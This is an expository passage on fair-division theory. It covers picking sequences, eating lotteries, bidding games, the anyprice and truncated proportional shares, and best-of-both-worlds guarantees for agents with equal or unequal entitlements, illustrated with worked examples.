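Instead of letting agents choose in random order, an organiser could ask for their values and pick the order that gives the highest total value. *Welfare-Optimal Serial Dictatorships have Polynomial Query Complexity* (2024) studies this for agents who take one item each. Some order always achieves the highest total that any assignment could. In the paper's two-agent example, the total is 17 if agent 1 goes first and 11 if agent 2 does, so a coin toss averages 14. But always using the better order would put agent 1 first every time, which gives up the equal chances that the random stage was meant to provide.

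The eating procedure keeps those chances and can still improve on choosing in random order. Feige and Huang do not apply it to roles, but it extends easily to them because each agent needs exactly one role. Suppose four agents divide eight goods under 12344321. Alice and Bob value the goods at 20, 16, 12, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1, and Carol and Dan value them at 19, 18, 11, 10, 7, 4, 3 and 0.

| | Role 1 | Role 2 | Role 3 | Role 4 |
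|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for Alice and Bob | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| Floor for Carol and Dan | 19 | 21 | 15 | 17 |

A uniform draw gives everyone 18 on average, and choosing in random order raises this to about 18.67. Random order falls short of what is possible because Alice and Bob sometimes choose first and second, and the second of them then takes role 2, which Carol and Dan both want more. Under the eating procedure, Alice and Bob share role 1 while Carol and Dan share role 2, and then each pair moves on to role 3 or role 4. One coin toss decides between Alice and Bob, another decides between Carol and Dan, and everyone averages 19.

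*A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance* (2016) describes eating as SD-efficient, meaning that no other lottery could improve one agent's chances, by her own ranking, without worsening someone else's. Eating also preserves the proportional guarantee. Because it is SD-envy-free, Alice has at least a *j*/*n* chance of getting one of her *j* favourite roles.

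The trade-off between the two procedures is the same for roles as for single goods. When agents choose in random order, an agent can envy another's chances, though for goods the √2 limit of Connor and colleagues applies if she values roles at their floors. Eating removes this envy, but an agent may gain by reporting a false ranking. Every agent must also rank all the roles, whereas agents who choose in turn each name just one.

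### Bidding for turns

With bidding, agents have no fixed roles. In the bidding game that Babaioff, Ezra and Feige introduced in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (2021), agents with equal entitlements start with equal budgets of artificial money. In each round, the highest bidder pays her bid and picks an item.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1/2, and Alice values four goods at 3, 1, 1 and 1. Her MMS is 3. If she bids her whole budget in the first round, she either wins the good worth 3 or loses to a bid that uses up Bob's budget, and can then buy the other three. If the goods were all worth 1, she could bid 1/4 each time and be sure of getting two. The sequence 1222 would suit the first case and 1221 the second, but a designer has to choose one sequence without knowing the values.

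Babaioff and Feige (2024), in *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, proved that when two agents have equal budgets, each can secure her full MMS in this game, whatever the other does. A picking sequence can guarantee at most two thirds of the MMS. With any number of agents and equal budgets, each can secure at least half of her MMS in the game.

However, bidding well is computationally hard. If two agents with the same valuation both play to secure their MMS, their bids produce an MMS split, and finding one is NP-hard. Babaioff and Feige give an efficient strategy that secures slightly less than half of the MMS. These guarantees also cover outcomes, not chances. If there is only one good and both agents bid everything, the tie-breaking rule decides who gets it, so that rule would have to be random to give them fair chances.

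In another version for two agents, the winner of each round pays her bid to the loser instead of to a bank. Meir, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Bidding Games and Efficient Allocations*, use it to sell items one at a time in a set order. They identify an equilibrium whose outcome is always Pareto-efficient: no other allocation would help one agent without hurting the other. In this equilibrium, an agent who starts with half the money prefers her bundle to what she would get in half of all possible allocations. Both results hold for any valuations, even when items are worth more together, like left and right shoes, but only if both agents know each other's values and play the equilibrium.

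## What if some agents are entitled to more than others?

Drawing roles uniformly at random gives every agent the same chances, which is unfair when their claims differ. Suppose Alice inherits half of an estate, while her late brother's children, Bob and Carol, inherit a quarter each. A uniform draw of three roles would guarantee Alice only a third of the total on average. The same problem arises with chores, where an agent with a larger responsibility should expect a larger share of the burden.

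When entitlements differ, an agent's proportional share is her entitlement multiplied by her value for all the goods. It is easy to give every agent this share in expectation. For Alice, Bob and Carol, one such lottery gives everything to Alice with probability 1/2, and to Bob or Carol with probability 1/4 each. A less crude lottery uses a picking sequence for four roles and gives Alice two of them, drawn at random. By the averaging argument, two of the four roles are worth at least half of the total to her on average. Limiting how bad the outcomes can be is harder and requires a standard that takes entitlements into account.

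### The anyprice share

The MMS works only for entitlements such as 1/3 or 1/4. An agent entitled to 1/3 can split the items into three bundles, but one entitled to 2/5 would need two and a half bundles. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige introduced the *anyprice share* (APS) for such cases in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*. The agent's entitlement is her budget, and an opponent sets prices for the items that add up to 1. For goods, her APS is the highest value she can afford whatever the prices are. For chores, she must take items whose prices add up to at least her responsibility, instead of 1/*n*.

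Suppose Alice is entitled to 2/5 of four goods that she values at 2, 1, 1 and 1. If the good worth 2 has a price of 2/5 or less, she buys it. Otherwise the other three cost less than 3/5 together, so she can afford the two cheapest. Either way she gets a value of 2. At prices of 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5, she can't afford a bundle worth more than 2, so her APS is 2. If the same numbers were costs and her responsibility were 2/5, similar reasoning would again give an APS of 2.

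An equivalent definition for goods doesn't use prices. The agent chooses bundles that each meet a target value and gives them weights that add up to 1. No good may appear in bundles whose total weight exceeds her entitlement. Her APS is the highest target she can reach this way. In the example, the bundle containing only the good worth 2 gets a weight of 2/5, and each of the three pairs of goods worth 1 gets a weight of 1/5. With equal entitlements, allowing only weights of 0 or 1/*n* gives the MMS, so the APS for goods is never below the MMS.

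Giving an agent several ordinary roles does badly by this standard. Suppose an agent responsible for a third of the chores holds three of nine round-robin roles, and the draw gives her the roles that get the three costliest chores. If those cost her 1 each and the rest cost her nothing, her total cost is 3. Her APS is only 1, because at any prices she can meet her budget by taking all the zero-cost chores and the highest-priced of the other three.

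### A sequence for unequal responsibilities

Feige and Huang instead design one role for each responsibility. For any list of responsibilities, they construct a picking sequence that keeps every greedy picker's cost at most 1.733 times her APS. Earlier methods achieved only a ratio of 2.

They again use the chore share, which never exceeds the APS. For an agent with responsibility *b*, let *k* be 1/*b* rounded down. Her chore share is the largest of her proportional share, the cost of her costliest chore, and the combined cost of her *k*-th and (*k* + 1)-th costliest chores. If *b* is 0.3, for example, *k* is 3. An opponent who prices each of her four costliest chores at 0.25 forces her to take two of them, so her APS is at least the combined cost of the third and fourth.

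We get the sequence by rounding a fractional allocation. As before, we can assume everyone ranks the chores alike, and we assign them in order, starting with the worst. At each chore, we add up the fractions each agent holds of this chore and all earlier ones. We give the chore to an agent whose total exceeds the number of whole chores she already has. Such an agent always exists, because at the *t*-th chore the agents' totals add up to *t*, and only *t* − 1 chores have been assigned.

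This rounding can raise an agent's cost above the cost of her fractions by at most the cost of the costliest chore she held only in part. If each agent starts with a fraction of every chore equal to her responsibility, her final cost is at most her proportional share plus the cost of her costliest chore. Each of these two amounts is at most her chore share, so her final cost is at most twice her chore share.

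Feige and Huang lower the ratio by changing the fractions before rounding them. They illustrate this with responsibilities of 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. Each cell in the table gives the fractions held by roles 1, 2 and 3.

| Chore, costliest first | Proportional split | With one whole chore each | After shifting later chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
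| 3 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 3/8, 5/8 |
| 5 to 8 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 0, 3/8, 5/8 | 0, 3/8, 5/8 |
| 9 onwards | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 0, 3/8, 5/8 |

1. Each role takes one of the three costliest chores whole, with the costliest going to the role with the least responsibility. In return, each role gives up fractions that add up to one chore, starting with the costliest. Role 1 gives up its eighth of each of the first eight chores.
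2. These exchanges assign too much of chore 3 and too little of chores 4 to 8, so the excess moves to the later chores.
3. Role 1 may now have too much, because its whole chore could cost as much as its holder's entire chore share. Feige and Huang therefore multiply each role's later fractions by a factor that rises with responsibility. In the example, the factors are 5/8, 1 and 3/2. The new fractions add up to more than 1, and trimming the excess leaves role 1 with no later chores.

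If role 3 takes the chore whenever it qualifies, rounding the last column gives the order 123 followed by repetitions of 33233232, starting with the costliest chore. The designer can write this list from the responsibilities alone.

The whole chores reduce the loss from rounding. An agent's first fractional chore now comes after her *k*-th costliest, so it costs at most half of her chore share instead of all of it. Her fractions may cost more than before, but suitable factors limit the sum. Feige and Huang show that the ratio is at most 1 + *t*/2, where *t* is the largest factor. The factors can't all be low, because the roles together must cover every chore. The lowest *t* that their construction allows is about 1.466, which gives a ratio of about 1.733.

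With equal responsibilities, the best proven ratio for picking sequences is 8/5. Feige and Huang left open whether unequal responsibilities make the problem harder or whether their proof is just weaker in that case.

### Which envy is still objectionable

An agent responsible for an eighth of the chores should have less to do than one responsible for half, so the second agent's envy of the first doesn't indicate unfairness. Feige and Huang object only when an agent envies someone with more responsibility for chores or a smaller entitlement to goods.

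They show that an agent in role *i* never feels such envy toward role *j* if and only if *j* has at least as many picks as *i* in every suffix of the picking sequence (the part from some round to the end). When this holds, we can match each of *i*'s picks with a later pick by *j*. A greedy picker in role *i* could have taken *j*'s chore at her earlier turn, so it costs her at least as much as the one she chose.

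If the condition fails, some suffix gives *i* more picks than *j*. Suppose this suffix has *k* rounds, and the holder of role *i* assigns a cost of 1 to *k* chores and 0 to the rest. If everyone shares her ranking, these *k* chores are left until the suffix, so she gets more of them than the holder of role *j* does. For goods, the condition is that the role with the larger entitlement has at least as many picks in every prefix.

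The order 123 33233232… fails this test because role 1 has the smallest responsibility but picks last and gets the most burdensome chore. A designer can avoid the problem by rounding the proportional split directly and giving each chore to the most responsible agent who qualifies. But the resulting sequence has a ratio of 2, and Feige and Huang proved that any sequence without such envy must come close to 2 in some cases.

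In their proof for ten agents and 81 chores, Alice is responsible for 9/81 of the chores and each of the others for 8/81.

1. Alice must pick last. Otherwise the final round alone would be a suffix in which a less responsible agent had more picks than she did.
2. The whole sequence is also a suffix, so Alice must have at least as many picks as anyone else. With 81 chores and ten agents, somebody has at least nine picks, so Alice has at least nine.
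3. Suppose one chore costs her 8 and the other 80 cost 1 each. In the worst case, the costly chore remains until the last round. She then pays at least 8 + 8 = 16.
4. Her APS is at most 10. Scale the prices so that they add up to 81 and she must spend 9. If the costly chore has a price of at least 9, she can take it alone and pay 8. Otherwise the other 80 have a total price of more than 72, so the ten with the highest prices are enough, and she pays 10.

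The ratio is therefore at least 16/10. With *n* agents and *n*(*n* − 2) + 1 chores, the same argument gives a lower bound of 2 − 4/*n*, which exceeds 1.733 when *n* is at least 15. The conflict arises even though Alice's responsibility is barely larger than anyone else's. If all the responsibilities were equal, a uniform draw could give anyone the last pick.

### Choosing roles in order of responsibility

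Feige and Huang resolve the conflict by letting agents choose their roles in order of responsibility, from least to most. Agents with the same responsibility choose in random order, as all agents do when entitlements are equal.

A risk-averse agent takes the role whose worst case is least bad for her. Agents with more responsibility choose from the roles she left, so she doesn't envy them. Agents with equal responsibilities have the same chance of each place in the queue, so they don't envy each other before the draw.

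Choosing also preserves the ratio of 1.733, even for an agent whose designed role has been taken by someone else. If we number the agents and roles from smallest responsibility to largest, then when the *i*-th agent chooses, the others have taken only *i* − 1 roles, so at least one of roles 1 to *i* is left. With that role, her cost is at most 1.733 times the chore share she would have if she had the responsibility the role was designed for. That responsibility is no larger than her own, and a chore share never falls as responsibility rises, so her cost is also at most 1.733 times her own chore share.

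But the procedure does not guarantee a proportional expected cost. Suppose the agents with responsibilities of 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2 face one chore that costs everyone 1 and many that cost nothing. The first two agents avoid role 1, so the third always gets the costly chore, although her proportional share is 1/2. If no two agents have the same responsibility, the order of choice involves no randomness.

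### Combining proportional costs with a limit on outcomes

A different lottery provides the missing ex-ante guarantee. Each agent starts with her proportional fraction of every chore, and a random rounding turns the fractions into picking sequences. Her expected cost is at most her proportional share. In every outcome, her cost is at most that share plus the cost of one chore, and therefore at most twice her APS. Feige and Huang sketched this result in 2022 and asked whether any lottery could keep the proportional guarantee with an ex-post ratio below 2.

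Babaioff and Feige answered a closely related question in 2024. They call a share *feasible* if some allocation can always give every agent her share. For chores, they proved that a lottery can be proportional ex-ante and keep each agent's cost in every outcome to at most twice any feasible share, and that no factor below two is possible, however small the responsibilities are.

This does not settle the question about the APS, as an example with three equal chores shows. Alice is responsible for 0.4 of the chores, and Bob and Carol for 0.3 each. A feasible share can promise that nobody with a responsibility of 0.4 or less takes more than one of the three chores. If everyone's responsibility is at most 0.4, there are at least three agents, so they can take at most one chore each. Otherwise, someone with a larger responsibility can take all three. A lottery that gives Bob and Carol at most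 0.9 chores each in expectation must give Alice at least 1.2, so she must sometimes take two chores, twice what the feasible share allows. But her APS is also two chores, because at equal prices one chore covers only a third of the total, less than her responsibility of 0.4. Whether a ratio below 2 is possible against the APS appears to be still open.

The corresponding results for goods are less favourable. Babaioff and Feige used the bidding game, with budgets equal to entitlements, to show that some allocation gives every agent at least half of any feasible share. They also showed that no larger fraction is always possible. For expected values alone, the best fraction is about 0.591. The limiting case has entitlements slightly above 1/2, 1/3, 1/7, 1/43 and so on. At most one agent can hold more than half, so that agent's feasible share can be everything. At most two can hold more than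 a third, so each of their feasible shares can be half in expectation. Continuing this way, the shares add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/42 + …, or about 1.691 times what there is to divide, so no method can give every agent more than 1/1.691, or about 0.591, of their share in expectation.

When entitlements are unequal, no lottery for goods can guarantee both proportionality ex-ante and a positive fraction of every feasible share ex-post. Suppose Alice is entitled to 51% of a single good and Bob to 49%. A feasible share for Alice can equal the good's full value, so guaranteeing her any positive fraction of it ex-post means always giving her the good. Bob then never gets it, although his proportional share is 49% of its value. With equal entitlements, a lottery can be proportional ex-ante and guarantee half of every feasible share ex-post.

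The conflict here arises from requiring the lottery to respect every feasible share, including one that entitles an agent with 51% to everything. The APS does not require this, because neither agent can afford the good if its price is 1. Both therefore have an APS of zero, and a weighted coin toss is acceptable.

### Weighted envy-freeness for goods

Another approach compares what agents receive relative to their entitlements. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (2019) began the study of this idea for indivisible items. An allocation is *weighted envy-free* (WEF) if, for any agents *i* and *j* with entitlements *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ and bundles Aᵢ and Aⱼ,

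*v*ᵢ(Aᵢ)/*w*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ(Aⱼ)/*w*ⱼ.

Under weighted envy-freeness, an agent entitled to twice as much as another should value her own bundle at least twice as highly as the other's. This condition relies on additive valuations. If two agents entitled to 1/3 and 2/3 each valued *x* identical goods at √*x*, they would receive 1/5 and 4/5 of the goods, because the larger bundle would have to be four times the size to be worth twice as much. Feige and Huang avoid such ratios by considering only who envies whom.

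WEF1 allows weighted envy that disappears when one good is removed from the envied bundle. In *Best of Both Worlds Fairness under Entitlements*, Aziz, Ganguly and Micha (2023) proved that in some cases no lottery is both WEF ex-ante and WEF1 ex-post. Their counterexample has two equal goods and two agents, Alice and Bob, with entitlements of 0.6 and 0.4. WEF ex-ante requires Alice to get exactly 1.2 goods on average, so she must sometimes get both. The table shows how Bob compares his bundle with hers when that happens, with each good worth 1 to him.

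| Change to the bundles | Bob's value ÷ 0.4 | Alice's bundle ÷ 0.6 | Does Bob's envy end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.33 | No |
| Remove one good from Alice's bundle | 0 | 1.67 | No |
| Give Bob a copy of one of her goods | 2.5 | 3.33 | No |
| Move one good from Alice to Bob | 2.5 | 1.67 | Yes |

The lottery therefore fails even a weaker version of WEF1, under which envy must disappear after either removing one good from the envied agent's bundle or giving the envious agent a copy of it. It satisfies *weighted envy-freeness up to one transfer* (WEF1T), under which envy must disappear after moving one good from the envied agent to the envious one.

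The example also rules out the tests between these. *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) studies a family of tests that remove a fraction *x* of a good's value from the envied bundle and add a fraction *y* to the envious agent's. When Alice gets both goods, Bob passes only if *y*/*w*₂ ≥ (2 − *x*)/*w*₁, where *w*₁ is Alice's entitlement and *w*₂ is Bob's. If Alice's entitlement is slightly more than half, *x* + *y* must be almost 2, so the only test in the family that works for all entitlements is the one that transfers the whole good.

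In *Best of Both Worlds: Agents with Entitlements*, Hoefer, Schmalhofer and Varricchio (2024) proved that for additive valuations and any entitlements, some lottery achieves this weaker combination of WEF ex-ante and WEF1T ex-post. Aziz and colleagues proved the same result. Hoefer and colleagues also ensured that every outcome is proportional up to one item, with each agent's proportional share based on her own entitlement.

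In the adapted eating procedure, agents eat at speeds proportional to their entitlements. Suppose Alice is entitled to 2/3 of three goods and Bob to 1/3. Alice ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and Bob ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*.

1. Both start on *a*. Alice eats twice as fast, so she gets two thirds of it and Bob gets one third.
2. Alice then eats all of *b* while Bob eats half of *c*.
3. They share the rest of *c*, and Alice ends up with a third of it and Bob with two thirds.

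Alice's fractions now add up to two goods, so the procedure splits her into two clones. One holds two thirds of *a* and a third of *b*, and the other holds two thirds of *b* and a third of *c*. Bob needs only one clone. In the draw, Alice gets *a* and *b* and Bob gets *c* with probability 2/3, while Alice gets *b* and *c* and Bob gets *a* with probability 1/3. The ex-ante guarantee holds for every additive valuation that fits the rankings.

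As in the equal case, eating can leave room for trades that would help everyone. Aziz and colleagues therefore give a second lottery, which starts from the fractional allocation that maximises a weighted version of Nash welfare. This lottery is WEF and Pareto-optimal ex-ante, and every outcome is Pareto-optimal and proportional up to one item. However, it requires numerical values, and they did not determine whether its outcomes are always WEF1T.

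The transfer test is considerably weaker than EF1. With equal entitlements, an outcome that gives one agent both of two equal goods passes the transfer test but fails EF1. In the example with entitlements of 0.6 and 0.4, Bob gets nothing one time in five. Always giving each agent one good would satisfy WEF1, but Alice would lose the extra fifth of a good she is entitled to on average.

The same conflict arises with two equal chores and responsibilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Alice must sometimes do both, and dropping one still leaves her envious of Bob, who does nothing. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (Panchapakesan and Vaish, 2026) uses the impossibility for chores to show that, in some cases, no payments can make any WEF1 allocation of chores weighted envy-free. *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) extends the positive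 result to mixtures of goods and chores. A WEF1 allocation always exists for these mixtures, but a lottery that is WEF ex-ante can guarantee only WEF1T in every outcome.

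## How can a lottery protect agents when a few goods hold most of the value?

A procedure can first draw lots for a very valuable good and then give the agents who miss out enough of the rest. When entitlements are equal, such a procedure can give every agent her proportional share in expectation and at least half of her MMS in every outcome. Lotteries designed for EF1 can leave an agent with far less, because EF1 allows one good to be left out when bundles are compared, and that good may be very valuable.

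### Nine large goods for ten agents

Babaioff and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has *n* agents, *n* − 1 large goods worth *n* each, and *n* small goods worth about 1 each. With ten agents, there are nine large goods worth 10 each and ten small ones. Each agent slightly prefers a different small good but values the ten together at exactly 10. The obvious solution gives one agent all the small goods and each of the others a large good. Everyone then has a bundle worth 10, which is both her proportional share and her MMS.

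The eating lottery never gives all ten small goods to one agent. Each agent eats a tenth of every large good and then all of her favourite small good, so she is certain to receive that small good. One agent gets no large good and ends up with a single small one, worth about a tenth of her MMS. The allocation is still EF1, because she would not envy any other agent once that agent's large good was removed.

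Other lotteries do no better. If the agents pick in a random order and repeat it in the second round, the last agent gets one small good. The lottery of Freeman and colleagues, which is based on the fractional allocation with the largest product of values, also gives each agent her favourite small good. Any lottery that is efficient ex-ante has this problem here. The problem does not require differences in taste. *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) describes the large goods as diamonds and the small ones as identical rocks. A lottery that gives everyone a rock, and a diamond to everyone except one agent chosen at random, is envy-free ex-ante and EF1 ex-post.

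An equal split of every good would be a suitable starting point in this example, but not in general. Here, drawing one agent at random to take all the small goods, and handing out the large ones at random, gives everyone a one-in-ten chance of each good. But Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026) proved in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* that in some cases no lottery that gives every agent an equal chance of each good can guarantee more than 1/*n* of the MMS in every outcome. The chances therefore have to depend on what the agents want.

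### The truncated proportional share

The proportional share is too demanding a standard for single outcomes, because it counts the full value of a good that only one agent can have. The MMS avoids this, but it is hard to compute. Babaioff and colleagues introduced a share that lies between them, the *truncated proportional share* (TPS). An agent's TPS is the largest number *t* for which

(1/*n*) × (the sum of min(v(g), *t*) over all goods *g*) = *t*.

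In other words, it is her proportional share after the value of every good worth more than *t* is reduced to *t*.

Suppose one of four agents values five goods at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The total is 20, so her proportional share is 5. Capping each good's value at 4.5 reduces the total to 2 + 3 + 4 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 18, and a quarter of that is 4.5. Any higher cap would exceed a quarter of the capped total, so her TPS is 4.5. Her MMS is 4, from the bundles {2, 3}, {4}, {5} and {6}.

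A simple way to calculate the TPS is to keep removing the best good, together with one agent, while that good is worth more than the average per agent. Here the average is 5 and the best good is worth 6, so it is removed. That leaves three agents and a total of 14, for an average of about 4.67. The next good is worth 5, so it is removed too. Two agents and a total of 9 remain, and no good is worth more than the average of 4.5, so the TPS is 4.5.

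The TPS never exceeds the proportional share, because capping values cannot raise their average. It is also never below the MMS. If the cap *t* equals the MMS, each bundle in the agent's best split into *n* bundles is still worth at least *t* after capping, because it either contains a good that reaches the cap and is worth *t* alone, or is unchanged. The average of the capped values is therefore at least *t*. If *t* rises further, the average eventually stops rising, so *t* and the average must become equal at some value no lower than the MMS.

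With one good and two agents, the truncated proportional share (TPS) and the maximin share (MMS) are both zero. In the example with nine large goods and ten small ones, all three shares are 10. *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* extends the TPS to agents with unequal entitlements.

### Drawing who gets an exceptional good

Babaioff and colleagues call a good *exceptional* for an agent if it is worth at least her TPS. Their algorithm starts with a lottery over these goods. In the following example, three agents divide four goods, and each agent has a proportional share of 8 and a TPS of 7.

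| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| Bob | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| Carol | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 24 |

Only *a* is exceptional, and all three agents want it. For each agent, the algorithm adds a dummy item that is worth her TPS to her and nothing to anyone else. It then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The solution gives each agent fractions of exceptional goods and dummies that add up to one item and are worth at least her proportional share to her, with the highest total value possible under these conditions.

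Such fractions always exist. Suppose *k* goods are exceptional for an agent. She can take 1/*n* of each and fill the remaining 1 − *k*/*n* with her dummy. By the definition of the TPS, the other goods are worth (*n* − *k*) × TPS to her, so her share of the dummy is worth exactly 1/*n* of their value. Adding her fractions of the exceptional goods gives her proportional share. In the example, each agent gets a third of *a* and two thirds of a dummy, worth 10/3 + 14/3 = 8.

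The rounding lemma turns these fractions into a lottery in which each agent draws either one exceptional good or her dummy. An agent who draws an exceptional good already has at least her TPS. An agent who draws her dummy is guaranteed at least her TPS on average from the rest of the procedure. If a good left over from the draw is exceptional for an agent with a dummy, she swaps the dummy for it.

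### Dividing what remains

Suppose Alice draws *a*. Bob and Carol each value the remaining goods, *b*, *c* and *d*, at 14 in total, so the average per agent is 7, the TPS they were promised. In general, the average is never lower than the TPS, because the capped values add up to *n* times an agent's TPS and each agent who has left took one good, which counts for at most one TPS.

Next, each remaining agent gets one good, and the leftover goods may or may not make up the difference for everyone. For example, Bob and Carol might get *b* and *c*, leaving *d*.

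| First good | Bob still needs | Carol still needs | Total fraction of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob *b*, Carol *c* | 2 of 4, or 1/2 of *d* | 2 of 3, or 2/3 of *d* | 7/6 |
| Bob *c*, Carol *b* | 2 of 4, or 1/2 of *d* | 1 of 3, or 1/3 of *d* | 5/6 |

The first matching would require more of *d* than there is, so the algorithm uses the second. The two totals average 1, which illustrates why a suitable matching always exists.

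1. Suppose *k* agents remain. Imagine that each of them receives each of her *k* favourite remaining goods with probability 1/*k*. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, there is a lottery over matchings with these probabilities.
2. Let *V* be an agent's value for all the remaining goods and *W* her value for her *k* favourites. Her target is *V*/*k*, and her first good is worth *W*/*k* on average, so on average she still needs (*V* − *W*)/*k*.
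3. The goods left over after the matching are worth at least *V* − *W* to her, since the agents have taken only *k* goods. She therefore needs no more than 1/*k* of the leftovers on average.
4. The needs of all *k* agents add up to at most 1 on average, so some matching has a total of at most 1. The algorithm finds one by choosing the matching with the smallest total, with each agent's need measured as a fraction of *V* − *W*.

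Each agent then gets the fraction she needs of every leftover good. A second linear program can improve on this by giving any spare fractions to agents who value them highly, including those who already have an exceptional good. In the example, the spare sixth of *d* can go to Bob, who values it more than Carol does. The rounding lemma then turns the fractions into whole goods. Bob gets *d* with probability 2/3 and Carol with probability 1/3, so Bob ends up with a value of 5 or 9 and Carol with 6 or 9.

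With nine large goods and ten small ones, the procedure finds the obvious solution. Nine agents each get a large good in the first draw, and the agent left with a dummy gets her favourite small good. Her need then equals all of the leftovers, so she also gets the other nine small goods.

### Why both guarantees hold

If we count each agent's dummy as worth her TPS, her expected value from the first draw is at least her proportional share. When she draws the dummy, the goods she receives later are worth at least her TPS in expectation. Her expected value over the whole procedure is therefore at least her proportional share.

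An agent with an exceptional good has at least her TPS in every outcome. An agent with a dummy loses at most the value of one leftover good in the rounding. If she values every leftover good at no more than half of her TPS, she still has at least half of her TPS afterward. If she values some leftover good at more than half of her TPS, the good she got in the matching is worth at least as much to her, because otherwise swapping the two would have improved the matching. So she already had at least half of her TPS before the leftovers were divided.

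Babaioff and colleagues show that every outcome is also proportional up to one item (Prop1). An outcome may not be Pareto-efficient, but the group can replace it with one that is and that leaves nobody worse off. This change preserves the other two guarantees but may break Prop1.

Unlike a picking sequence, this procedure needs each agent's numerical value for every good. Rankings alone would not be enough to guarantee any constant fraction of the MMS.

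### A lottery with one outcome per agent

The first draw can have up to 4*n* results, and for each result, rounding the leftovers can have up to *m* + 1. With ten agents and 19 goods, the lottery can therefore have up to 800 outcomes. Babaioff and colleagues use another linear program to reduce the number to at most *n*, which is ten in this example.

A linear program assigns each outcome a weight and minimises the total weight, subject to the condition that each agent's weighted value is at least her proportional share. There is one such condition per agent, so the program has an optimal solution with at most as many positive weights as there are agents. The original probabilities meet the conditions and sum to 1, so the minimum total is at most 1. If it is less than 1, scaling the weights up to turn them into probabilities can only raise the expected values.

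The example has six outcomes to begin with.

| Alice, Bob and Carol get | Values to them | Original probability | Reduced lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*; *c*, *d*; *b* | 10, 9, 6 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| *a*; *c*; *b*, *d* | 10, 5, 9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| *c*, *d*; *a*; *b* | 9, 10, 6 | 2/9 | 0 |
| *c*; *a*; *b*, *d* | 5, 10, 9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| *b*, *d*; *c*; *a* | 9, 5, 10 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| *b*; *c*, *d*; *a* | 5, 9, 10 | 1/6 | 0 |

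In the reduced lottery, Alice and Bob each expect 8 and Carol expects about 8.33. Every outcome gives Alice and Bob at least 5 each and Carol at least 6. These minimums equal the agents' maximin shares and are well above half of the TPS.

A short list also makes the lottery easier to check. Each agent can add up her values for the three outcomes and confirm that she expects her proportional share, without knowing how the organiser found them.

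### Why half is nearly the limit for the TPS

Suppose *n* agents divide 2*n* − 1 goods that are each worth 1 to everyone. The TPS is (2*n* − 1)/*n*, because no good is worth more than the average share. There are too few goods for everyone to get two, so somebody gets at most one. Therefore, no allocation can guarantee every agent more than *n*/(2*n* − 1) of her TPS. This fraction is 2/3 for two agents and 10/19 (about 53%) for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as *n* grows.

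Babaioff and colleagues show that this fraction is always achievable when there is no requirement on chances, and that any EFX allocation would achieve it. Removing the least valuable good from a bundle of two or more leaves at least half of the bundle's value, so in an EFX allocation an agent's own bundle is worth at least half as much to her as any other agent's bundle with more than one good. Removing the other agents who have one good each, along with their goods, cannot lower her TPS. If *r* agents remain, including her, the remaining goods are worth at most 2*r* − 1 times as much to her as her own bundle. Her TPS is at most the average value per remaining agent, which is at most (2 − 1/*r*) times the value of her bundle, and therefore at most (2 − 1/*n*) times that value.

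Their paper left open whether a lottery can combine this fraction with full proportionality ex-ante. Feige (2026), in *On best of both worlds allocations with subadditive valuations*, achieves the fraction but gives up full proportionality ex-ante. The agents come forward in random order. If an agent's favourite remaining good is worth more than *n*/(2*n* − 1) of her proportional share, she takes it and leaves. The other agents divide the remaining goods by a fixed method. Every outcome gives each agent at least *n*/(2*n* − 1) of her TPS, but her expected value is only guaranteed to be the same fraction of her proportional share. For ten agents, the guarantee on outcomes rises from 50% to about 53% of the TPS, while the guarantee on expected value falls from 100% to about 53% of the proportional share. Feige considers this the less desirable combination, and few agents seem likely to prefer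 it.

The limit applies to the TPS but not to the MMS, which is up to (2*n* − 1)/*n* times smaller. With the 2*n* − 1 equal goods, the MMS is 1, so any outcome that gives everyone at least one good meets it. Half of the TPS can therefore be much more than half of the MMS. However, a stronger bound on the TPS cannot provide a general MMS guarantee above this limit.

### Envy in the outcomes

Guaranteeing each agent half of her TPS still allows some plainly uneven outcomes. In an example from Babaioff and Frosh, two agents divide four equal goods by tossing a coin, and the winner gets three. Each agent expects two goods, but the loser gets only one, which is half of both her MMS and her TPS. The outcome is not EF1, because the winner would have more than the loser even without one of those three goods.

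The algorithm would divide those four goods evenly, but it can violate EF1 in a case almost as simple. Suppose Alice and Bob both value four goods at 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each has a TPS of 4.5, and no good is exceptional. If Alice gets the good worth 3 in the matching and Bob gets one worth 2, Alice needs another 1.5 to reach her TPS and Bob needs another 2.5. The two leftover goods are worth 4 together, which is exactly the total they need.

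| Alice gets | Bob gets | Probability | EF1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 3/4 | Yes |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 2 | 1/4 | No |

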